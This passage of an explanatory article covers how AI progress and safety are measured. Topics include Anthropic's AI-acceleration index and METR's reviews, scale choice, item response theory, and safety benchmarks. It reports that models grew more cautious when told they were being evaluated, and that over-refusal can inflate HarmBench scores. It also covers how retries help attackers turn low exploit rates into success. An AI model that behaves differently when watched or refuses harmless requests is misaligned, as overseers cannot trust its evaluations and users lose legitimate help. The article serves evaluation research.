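| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

Moving the breakpoint barely changes the earlier slope but more than doubles the later one. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later line covers only the two months up to Mythos Preview, so each extra point in Mythos Preview's score adds about 6 points a year to its slope and nearly 0.4 to the ratio.

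That score is also imprecise. Most of the benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, and standard errors grow quickly near the ceiling. Anthropic calculated its error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. These error bars are probably too narrow, because any two subsamples share most of their benchmarks. For a simple average, 80% subsamples vary only half as much as fresh full-size samples would.

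Counting only record-setting models also affects the ratio. In the card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic put that model 1.0 point above the line fitted to the records up to Opus 4.6, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 set no record, so it didn't count toward the ratio. One argument for this rule is that the most capable model is usually the one that matters for safety. But the rule also keeps a release like Opus 4.7, which was close to the old trend, from bringing the ratio back down.

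Anthropic tested the ratio by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models. It calls the ratio relatively stable in one part of the card, but says in the conclusion that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method. The direction of the change is much better supported than its size. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty.

### Why Anthropic concluded that AI had not doubled the pace

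Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, even though a ratio between 1.86 and 4.3 looks like a doubling. The threshold concerns acceleration caused by AI, and a trend line can't show what caused it. Anthropic gave four reasons for its conclusion, none of which comes from the AECI.

Anthropic's most direct evidence is that it traced the gains to particular advances by human researchers, who said in interviews that the AI models of the time had given them no significant help. Anthropic acknowledges that this evidence is also the hardest for it to substantiate in public, because the advances are confidential.

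It also points out that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects whatever help earlier models gave, while the threshold concerns what Mythos Preview would do for its successors. This is correct, but it also means the slope can't show that Mythos Preview won't double the pace of progress.

Another argument starts from a survey in which technical staff estimated how much Mythos Preview multiplied their productivity. The geometric mean of their estimates was about 4. Anthropic argues that progress speeds up much less than people do because research also needs computing power to test ideas. It estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity multiplier roughly ten times larger, or about 40. If the pace of progress grows as a power of productivity, the exponent is 0.19, and a multiplier of 4 would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

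Anthropic followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than people first thought, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out a human's plan. Anthropic admits to some selection bias, because it checked only the positive claims.

The factor that weighed most was daily use of the model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer judged, from talking to employees and watching their work, that the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. A result of one in 18 is statistically compatible with up to about a quarter of all staff holding that view. METR (2026), in its review of Anthropic's previous risk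 report, had judged that a similar staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its size, framing and coarse answer options.

Anthropic relied on judgment partly because its tests had become too easy. It used to give models a set of research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them couldn't be accelerating research much. Mythos Preview passed nearly all of them, as had the models just before it, so the tasks could no longer rule out substantial acceleration. Anthropic suggests that the AECI can be used for this instead, because if overall progress hasn't accelerated, AI can't be accelerating it. That reasoning holds only if nothing else is slowing progress at the same time.

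### From "not yet" to "met"

Later system cards did not settle the question. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the card for a Haiku model put the ratio at about 1.7 and that the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5.

In a risk report published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. The data are too noisy to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so "roughly two" would have been a better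 summary than "not yet". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

METR also spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors between 1.1 and 2.9. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace, though it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

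METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. Readers can't check the 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The public version therefore relies on the AECI more than METR did.

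Including other developers' models lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The weak link between internal and public benchmarks could presumably also contribute.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist gives a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI's progress on the public ECI roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the two doublings don't mean the industry is moving four times as fast as it used to. Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may simply be the gain from large-scale training in reasoning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*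 (2026) also credits reasoning models with the acceleration it found in three of four measures up to April. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025 but thinks AI is the main reason the pace is still high, and the public scores are consistent with either explanation.

A single jump can also look like a faster trend. Suppose scores rise by 15 points a year, except that one unusually large model adds 6 points overnight in the middle of a year. A straight line fitted to many models spread evenly over that year has a slope of 24 points a year, 1.6 times the old pace, even though the pace was the same before and after the jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a new trend. The later slope was then 1.63 or 1.69 times the earlier one, depending on when the new trend begins, so a jump could explain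 part of the 1.9 ratio but not all of it. According to Mowshowitz, one could still have argued from the public models alone that there was only a jump, but the unreleased models in METR's chart rule that out.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers would have to work for the overall pace of progress to double. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labor must speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's April estimate was about 40. Staff now informally report an uplift of about 12 times, which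 would be enough for a doubling by Cotra's estimate but would speed up progress only about 1.6 times by Anthropic's.

By July 2026 Anthropic had reworded the threshold. According to Cotra, it now applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided AI is a plausible cause. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models.

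In April, Anthropic said the threshold was not met, partly because the slope measures past progress. Under the new wording, a forecast is enough to meet the threshold. The AECI can inform such a forecast, but existing models' scores cannot confirm it.

### Why order is safer than distance

All these ratios assume that equal distances on the scale are equal amounts of progress. Suppose a company's best model has a skill of 0 in one year, 1 in the next and 3 in the year after. The gain doubles from 1 to 2. But we can relabel every skill with the formula log₂(1 + θ), which turns 0, 1 and 3 into 0, 1 and 2, and the acceleration disappears:

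| | Skill θ, in logits | log₂(1 + θ) | exp(θ) | Success on a question with b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 27% |
| Second year | 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 50% |
| Third year | 3 | 2 | 20.1 | 88% |
| Second gain divided by first gain | 2 | 1 | 10 | 1.6 |

The new labels keep the models in the same order. If we rewrite the response curve to match, they also predict the same answers, so no data could show which set of labels is right. Converting to percentages doesn't settle whether progress is accelerating either, because the result depends on the question. On a question with b = 0, success rises from 50% to 73% to 95%, so the gains are 23 and then 22 percentage points, with no acceleration.

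The usual reply to the argument that capability has no natural unit is that the logistic curve supplies one. A one-logit gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by 2.7 on every question, whatever the starting point. But on the log₂ scale, the first unit multiplies the odds by 2.7 and the second by 7.4. If we require the logistic form, we can only shift or stretch the scale, and neither changes the ratio of two slopes.

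The reply is right about the mathematics, but it doesn't establish that equal steps in log odds are equal steps in capability. The Rasch model works just as well if we record exp(θ) instead of θ. The odds of success are then the test taker's number divided by the question's, which is at least as simple as the usual formula. On that scale, the same three models show a tenfold acceleration. Benchmark scores also may not follow a logistic curve, and the choice of curve matters most where benchmarks are scarce, as they are for the newest models.

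The choice of scale also affects how fast time horizons seem to grow. A steady rise in the AECI corresponds roughly to a steady doubling of the horizon, so anyone counting hours instead of doublings would see explosive growth in a year when the index rose at a constant pace. But a steady doubling can also hide a change of pace in terms of difficulty, because Nguyen and Fithian found some tenfold steps in the horizon much harder for AI models than others.

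Some claims about pace depend only on how a scale ranks the models. If one developer matches another's model seven months after its release, the lag is seven months on any scale that ranks the models the same way. The same is true of comparing speeds over the same stretch. If one developer took twelve months to get from the level of model A to the level of model B, and another took six, the second was twice as fast over that stretch. Anthropic's slope ratio also depends on the distances between scores, because it compares recent progress at the top of the scale with earlier progress lower down. "Two years of progress in one" means two years at the old pace, extended to levels that no model had reached at that pace.

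OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, weighs its use as a basis for common limits on development. Loss has a fixed unit and doesn't depend on a choice of benchmarks. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Equal drops in loss also don't mean equal gains in capability, since the same drop could bring a large gain in dangerous skills at one level of loss and hardly any at another.

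### A price index that needs distances

Removing suspect benchmarks can leave a ranking almost unchanged but greatly change a result that depends on the distances between scores. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures how fast the price of AI has fallen at constant quality. It combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 models. The monthly change in its price index is the change in average log price minus β times the change in the models' average capability, where β is the extra log price that buyers pay for one more unit of capability.

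Ten anchor benchmarks hold the capability scale together over time. Zhu could test nine of them for differential item functioning between models released at different times, and six showed it, a pattern consistent with leaked questions. Zhu then refitted the scale without those six. The new ranking of models had a correlation of 0.998 with the old one, but the price trend changed a great deal:

| How the study treats error in the capability estimates | Annual fall in log price, all ten anchors | Annual fall without the six | Difference (95% interval) |
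|---|---|---|---|
| Draws 20 plausible values for each model | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |
| Pulls imprecise estimates toward the typical value | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Takes the estimates as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |

In the last row, the annual price decline shrinks from 59% to 32%. The effect is unclear under the first treatment, which Zhu had chosen in advance, and the study doesn't establish which treatment is correct. The first treatment draws its values without using the prices, which weakens the estimated link between price and capability and so shrinks the effect of removing the anchors.

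The study shows that a stable ranking is weak evidence for the stability of any statistic that uses distances between scores. It isn't direct evidence against a slope ratio such as Anthropic's. Removing the six anchors cut β by about half, but the average capability of the models on sale rose by a similar amount over the period, 1.48 standard deviations with all ten anchors and 1.55 without the six. Anthropic's own stress tests were a more direct check because they removed benchmarks and recalculated the slope ratio.

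More careful statistical modelling won't help much if the tests become too easy for AI models. METR reports that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities of public models are getting harder to measure.

### "Below expert level" does not mean "cannot do it"

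Safety claims often use the scale to place a model below some level of human skill. Suppose experts succeed at a dangerous task half the time, so their skill equals its difficulty, and a model is one logit below them. The model is below expert level but still succeeds 27% of the time. In ten independent tries, it has a 96% chance (1 − 0.73¹⁰) of succeeding at least once.

| Logits below the task's difficulty | Success in one try | At least one success in 10 tries | At least one success in 100 tries | Tries needed for a better than even chance |
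|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 96% | over 99.9% | 3 |
| 2 | 12% | 72% | over 99.9% | 6 |
| 3 | 5% | 38% | 99% | 15 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 7% | 49% | 104 |

These figures assume that the tries are independent, but real tries often aren't. The 27% could also mean that the model always solves 27% of the tasks at this difficulty and never solves the rest, in which case ten tries are no better than one. Real results usually fall between these two cases. Suppose a model always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest, much like GPT-5 on METR's tasks of around two hours. Its average success rate is 50%. Ten tries raise that to 67%, whereas independent tries would raise it to 99.9%. An evaluator can measure how much extra tries help by running the model many times on each task and publishing the results for each task instead of one average.

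Extra tries are most useful to an attacker who can see which one worked, as with software exploits, which either run or don't. Working with Mozilla, Anthropic had found security flaws in the Firefox browser, and Claude Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. If that means 400, the success rate is 0.5%, more than 5 logits below an even chance. That rate would look like zero in a benchmark average, but an attacker who can make 400 attempts needs only one to work. But if every failed attempt takes weeks of laboratory work or alerts the victim, the success rate of a single try is the better guide.

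An adjusted score also reflects only the performance a model showed during testing. In outside cybersecurity tests, Mythos Preview's results were still improving when it reached the cap on how much text it could generate, so they were a lower limit on its capability.

A model that fails every attempt in an evaluation may still be able to do the task. If it fails ten independent tries, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, with 95% confidence. A model whose ability is one logit below the task's difficulty has almost exactly that success rate, and would probably succeed within the next ten tries. A hundred failures lower the limit to 3%, but at that rate an attacker who made another hundred tries would still have a 95% chance of at least one success. To support a claim that a model can't do something, evaluators therefore need to make many more attempts than an attacker could.

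## Adjusted scores on safety benchmarks

Many safety claims are about what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. For example, a model may be able to help with a dangerous request and still refuse. Researchers can fit the usual item response models to these tendencies by recording 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, but the resulting θ is harder to interpret than one that measures skill.

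Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that a model's skills show in how its behavior varies with the demands of a task, and its tendencies in how its behavior varies with incentives, such as signs that someone is monitoring it. Measuring a tendency therefore means changing the incentives and recording how the behavior changes. A benchmark average shows only how a model behaves under one mix of incentives. Voudouris and colleagues think IRT doesn't fix this, because it infers difficulty from the pattern of answers, without a theory of what makes a model more or less likely to refuse.

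A tendency can also change without any change in skill. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes an experiment in which researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This raised the models' θ on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, by a median of 1.69 logits. On a question with a discrimination of 1, that would raise the chance of a refusal from 50% to 84%. Person-fit statistics flagged only 35% of these runs, because a model that is more cautious about everything looks like an ordinary model with a higher θ.

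### Too little and too much caution

More skill normally helps, but a tendency can be too strong as well as too weak. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, but a reckless model takes the 1% chance and an overcautious one takes the $10. Their response model therefore gives each question a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

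P = A / [(1 + exp(−a(θ − l))) × (1 + exp(−a(u − θ)))]

The chance of success is highest midway between the limits, where the constant A sets it to 100%, and drops to about 50% at either limit. Without an upper limit, the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter logistic (2PL) model.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried this on four tendencies, including risk aversion, by instructing models to show more or less of each. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behavior on others, and combining them with measures of skill predicted results better than either alone. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, have since published questions for 28 tendencies, though refusing harmful requests isn't among them. The limits are still rough. An AI model that judged each question's limits without seeing the intended ones matched both limits exactly on only 30.5%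 of questions, and came within one level of both, on a seven-level scale, on 83.2%.

Safety benchmarks normally use the ordinary curve, so a model that refuses everything gets the highest possible score on a set of harmful requests. It no longer does if the set also includes harmless requests. Suppose a model is more likely than not to refuse a harmful request when its caution is above 0, and to answer a harmless one when its caution is below 2, with a = 1 for every request. A model with caution of −2 refuses 12% of the harmful requests and answers 98% of the harmless ones. A model with caution of 4 refuses 98% of the harmful requests and answers 12% of the harmless ones. Both average 55%, while a model with caution of 1 gets 73% on each type of request.

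This trade-off is strong in real data. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* covers 192 models and eight safety benchmarks. Models' θ on HarmBench correlated at 0.89 with their θ on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests. But both had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with θ on OR-Bench-Hard, where models score higher for answering harmless requests that look harmful. A developer can therefore raise a model's HarmBench score by making it refuse more of everything.

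### Safety mixed with reasoning

A high safety score can also come from better understanding. *BenchMIRT*, a method that the research institute Ai2 released in September 2026, analyzes safety and reasoning questions together. Ai2 fitted a multidimensional response model to the results of 100 AI models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six about reasoning and ten about safety. The fitting used no information about what each benchmark tested, but every run produced the same two main dimensions, which Ai2 interprets as safety and general reasoning.

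Some safety benchmarks also measured reasoning. WildJailbreak contains harmful prompts as well as harmless ones that check for excessive refusal. Results on the harmful prompts mostly followed the safety dimension, while results on the harmless ones followed reasoning. Scores on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, also followed reasoning much more than safety. One BBQ question is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model has to keep track of who is who to answer it, so a low score may reflect confusion as well as prejudice.

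The association doesn't show why the scores move together. Newer models may both reason better and have had more training against stereotypes. Either way, a developer can gain points on BBQ just by releasing a more capable model. *Safetywashing* (2024) warned that developers can present such gains in capability as progress on safety.

A model can also appear safe because it lacks knowledge. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab counts right answers on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, as scientific skill. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) counts the same answers as unsafe, so a model that guesses at random among four options appears 75% safe. Ai2 also counted right answers on WMDP as unsafe, and found that models with stronger reasoning got lower safety scores.

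The number of dimensions depends on which questions the analysis includes. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* included no reasoning benchmarks and settled on three dimensions, which it calls refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Ai2's two dimensions therefore don't show how many tendencies make up safety.

### One HarmBench score for two developers

Ai2 also found that HarmBench's copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, had much less to do with safety than the rest of the benchmark. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects comparisons between developers. They used results from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard, for 81 models, none newer than November 2025. They kept 398 of HarmBench's 400 questions: 199 direct requests, 99 requests within a longer context, and 100 requests for copyrighted text.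 A response counted as safe only if both AI judges gave it full marks, and 67% of responses passed.

One score for the whole benchmark didn't describe these results well. A response model with a separate score for each type of question gave the actual result a typical probability of 77%, compared with 72% for the best single-score model. Much of the difference seems to come from the copyright questions. Without them, separating direct from contextual requests raised the figure only from 75% to 76%. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether an AI model reproduces copyrighted text depends mostly on what it memorized in training, not on whether it recognizes a request as harmful.

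They then tested for differential item functioning between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. The strict threshold in the table allows a 5% chance of any false flag in each set of questions tested. The looser one allows a 5% chance of a false flag on each question, or about 20 false flags in all.

| Models matched on | Flags, Mantel-Haenszel, strict | Flags, logistic regression, strict | Flags, Mantel-Haenszel, looser |
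|---|---|---|---|
| One score for all 398 questions | 13 | 17 | 94 |
| A separate score for each type of question | 1 | 2 | 50 |

Matching models on a single total score can produce such flags. Suppose developer A's models refuse 95% of dangerous requests and 60% of copyright requests, while developer B's refuse 90% and 85%. If an A model and a B model have the same total, the A model will usually have done better on dangerous requests and worse on copyright requests. Questions of both types may then show DIF, although matching the models separately on each type would remove it.

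The same example shows why one number is a poor basis for ranking developers. With HarmBench's mix of questions, A's models average 86% and B's 89%. If the benchmark had half as many copyright questions, A's would lead 90.0% to 89.3%. The real averages were 87% for OpenAI and 89% for Anthropic, a gap too small to establish which developer's models refuse dangerous requests more reliably.

The drop in flags doesn't show that the two developers' models behave alike, either. Matching models on their copyright scores hides any general difference in how often they refuse copyright requests, and Stewart and colleagues accept that their method can hide real differences like this. Also, 50 flags remain at the looser threshold, well above the 20 expected by chance.

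The 2PL in the one-score analysis fitted even the answers used to estimate it worse than the Rasch model did. This is a problem because a 2PL can reproduce any Rasch fit, so it should fit those answers at least as well. If the DIF tests used skill estimates from this 2PL, as they probably did, some of the 13 flags may come from poor matching on skill. The finding that HarmBench needs more than one score is more reliable, because it also holds when every fit uses the Rasch model.

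### Separating caution from the effect of language

A model's safety score can also change when someone translates the questions. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, ran 16 models, most of them at several randomness settings, on 315 prompts in ten languages. Each of the 61 resulting configurations answered every prompt ten times in each language. The response model splits the chance of a safe response into separate effects:

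P = 1 / (1 + exp(−α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]))

Here θ is the model's overall caution, and δ is how much that caution changes in a particular language. The prompt's difficulty in English is β, the general effect of the language is γ, the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language is τ, and the discrimination is α. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

For example, with α = 1, a model with θ = 2 has an 88% chance of responding safely to an English prompt with β = 0. If δ = −0.3 and γ = 0.2 in another language, the chance falls to 82%. If the prompt also has τ = 0.5 in that language, the chance falls to 73%.

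As in any DIF analysis, the answers alone can't separate a general effect (γ) from a shift in every prompt (τ), so Zhang and colleagues needed anchor prompts that are about equally difficult in every language, apart from γ. They considered prompts with safe responses between 5% and 95% of the time, compared each prompt's curve in English with its curves in the other languages, and kept the 40 that differed least on average. The usual method of repeatedly removing flagged questions had left no anchors at all. (Even with anchors, the answers can't separate γ from δ, so that split depends on the statistical priors.)

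They tested this procedure on simulated data in which they knew which prompts had DIF. The table shows how many of the 40 chosen anchors were bad:

| Prompts with DIF | Bad anchors, DIF balanced in both directions | Bad anchors, DIF all in one direction | Bad anchors, DIF drawn from the real estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.1% | 8.8% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 33.8% | 17.3% |
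| 50% | 4.2% | 60.4% | 27.0% |

When half the prompts are harder in translation and none are easier, the procedure does worse than choosing anchors at random. The last column is more reassuring, but it assumes the estimates that the anchors produced, so Zhang and colleagues treat it only as a consistency check. In the real data, the anchors were better than the other candidates but far from perfect. Logistic regression flagged them for non-uniform DIF in an average of 3.0 of the nine other languages, compared with 5.6 for the other candidates.

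Results about whole models are more robust than results about single prompts. When Zhang and colleagues replaced English as the reference language with each of the other languages, the rankings of models by θ still correlated at 0.88 on average. But two of the resulting lists of the 100 largest τ values typically shared only about 55 entries. Some extreme τ values came from translation errors, such as "hot-wire a car" becoming "warm a car".

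They also found that 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, contrary to what earlier work had suggested. Different settings of the same model behave almost identically, so it is better to count separate models, of which 6 of 16 were least safe in English. Some safe responses in other languages could have come from models that didn't understand the prompt. In the one model family where this seemed likely, it accounted for about 2% of responses, too few to change the result.

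Even so, θ reflects refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful ones. An AI judge rated 45 of the 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, and refusing those also counted as safe.

### Same score, different failures

Adjusted scores can separate models that look almost equally safe. On a set of 1,000 prompts from Anthropic, Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, yet their adjusted scores (θ) ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. A model with 99.9% safe responses scored nearly five units above one with 95.7%. The difference is real, since the first model gave about one unsafe response and the second about 43, but θ doesn't show whether that one response was the most dangerous of all.

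Suppose a benchmark has 200 prompts of difficulty 0, and an unsafe response to any of four of them could help someone kill thousands of people. The two models in the table each give ten unsafe responses:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses to the 196 ordinary prompts | 10 | 6 |
| Unsafe responses to the four gravest prompts | 0 | 4 |
| Safe responses overall | 95% | 95% |
| θ in the Rasch model | 2.94 | 2.94 |
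| θ in a 2PL with a = 0.5 for the gravest prompts and 1 for the rest | 2.96 | 3.20 |
| θ in the Rasch model without the gravest prompts | 2.92 | 3.46 |

The Rasch model would give A and B the same θ even if the prompts varied in difficulty, because θ depends only on the number of safe responses. The 2PL makes B look safer if the most serious prompts have low discrimination, and discrimination doesn't reflect how much harm a bad response could do.

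Analysts might well drop the most serious prompts, as in the last row, if every model in the calibration refuses them. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* removed questions with no variation in responses, and Spagliardi and colleagues removed those with almost none. The same rule would delete a prompt that every model answers dangerously.

If analysts keep prompts that nearly every other model refuses, person-fit statistics can flag B for failing the easiest prompts. They can't flag B in this example, where all the prompts are equally difficult. Weighting prompts by potential harm would separate A from B, but the score would still be an average.

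### Averages and worst cases

An average failure rate of 0.5% on 200 prompts could be spread evenly, or it could come from one prompt on which the model always fails. A claim about the worst case depends on which is true. Adjusting for difficulty doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the usual formula assumes that no prompt is a special weakness of one model.

Suppose a model refuses a typical harmful prompt 99% of the time, and its log odds of refusing vary from prompt to prompt in a normal distribution. The worst case depends mainly on how much they vary:

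| Standard deviation, in logits | Average refusal rate | Refusal rate on the worst of 100 prompts | Refusal rate on the worst of 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 98% | 89% | 68% |
| 2 | 96% | 40% | 4% |

From the first row to the last, the average refusal rate falls by about three percentage points, while the rate on the worst of 10,000 prompts falls by 95. The true figures could be worse, because the variation may not be normally distributed. A person looking for dangerous help also doesn't choose prompts at random, so the average may be a poor predictor of what that person would get.

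Shorter tests make rare failures even harder to find. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that about ten adaptively chosen questions reproduce the full HarmBench ranking with a correlation of at least 0.92. But if four of 400 prompts are the most serious, ten random prompts have about a 10% chance of including any of them, and adaptive selection doesn't prioritize them either.

Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior, is better suited to finding such failures. Voudouris and colleagues object that it samples a tiny, hand-picked set of situations, so it doesn't measure how strong a tendency is. Red-teaming can disprove a claim that the model never fails, but it can't prove one.

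Evaluators can support a narrower claim by choosing the most serious prompts in advance, running each one many times and reporting each result separately. If a model refuses a prompt in all 300 independent runs, evaluators can be 95% confident that its failure rate on that prompt is below 1%, but the rate could be higher for a differently worded request.
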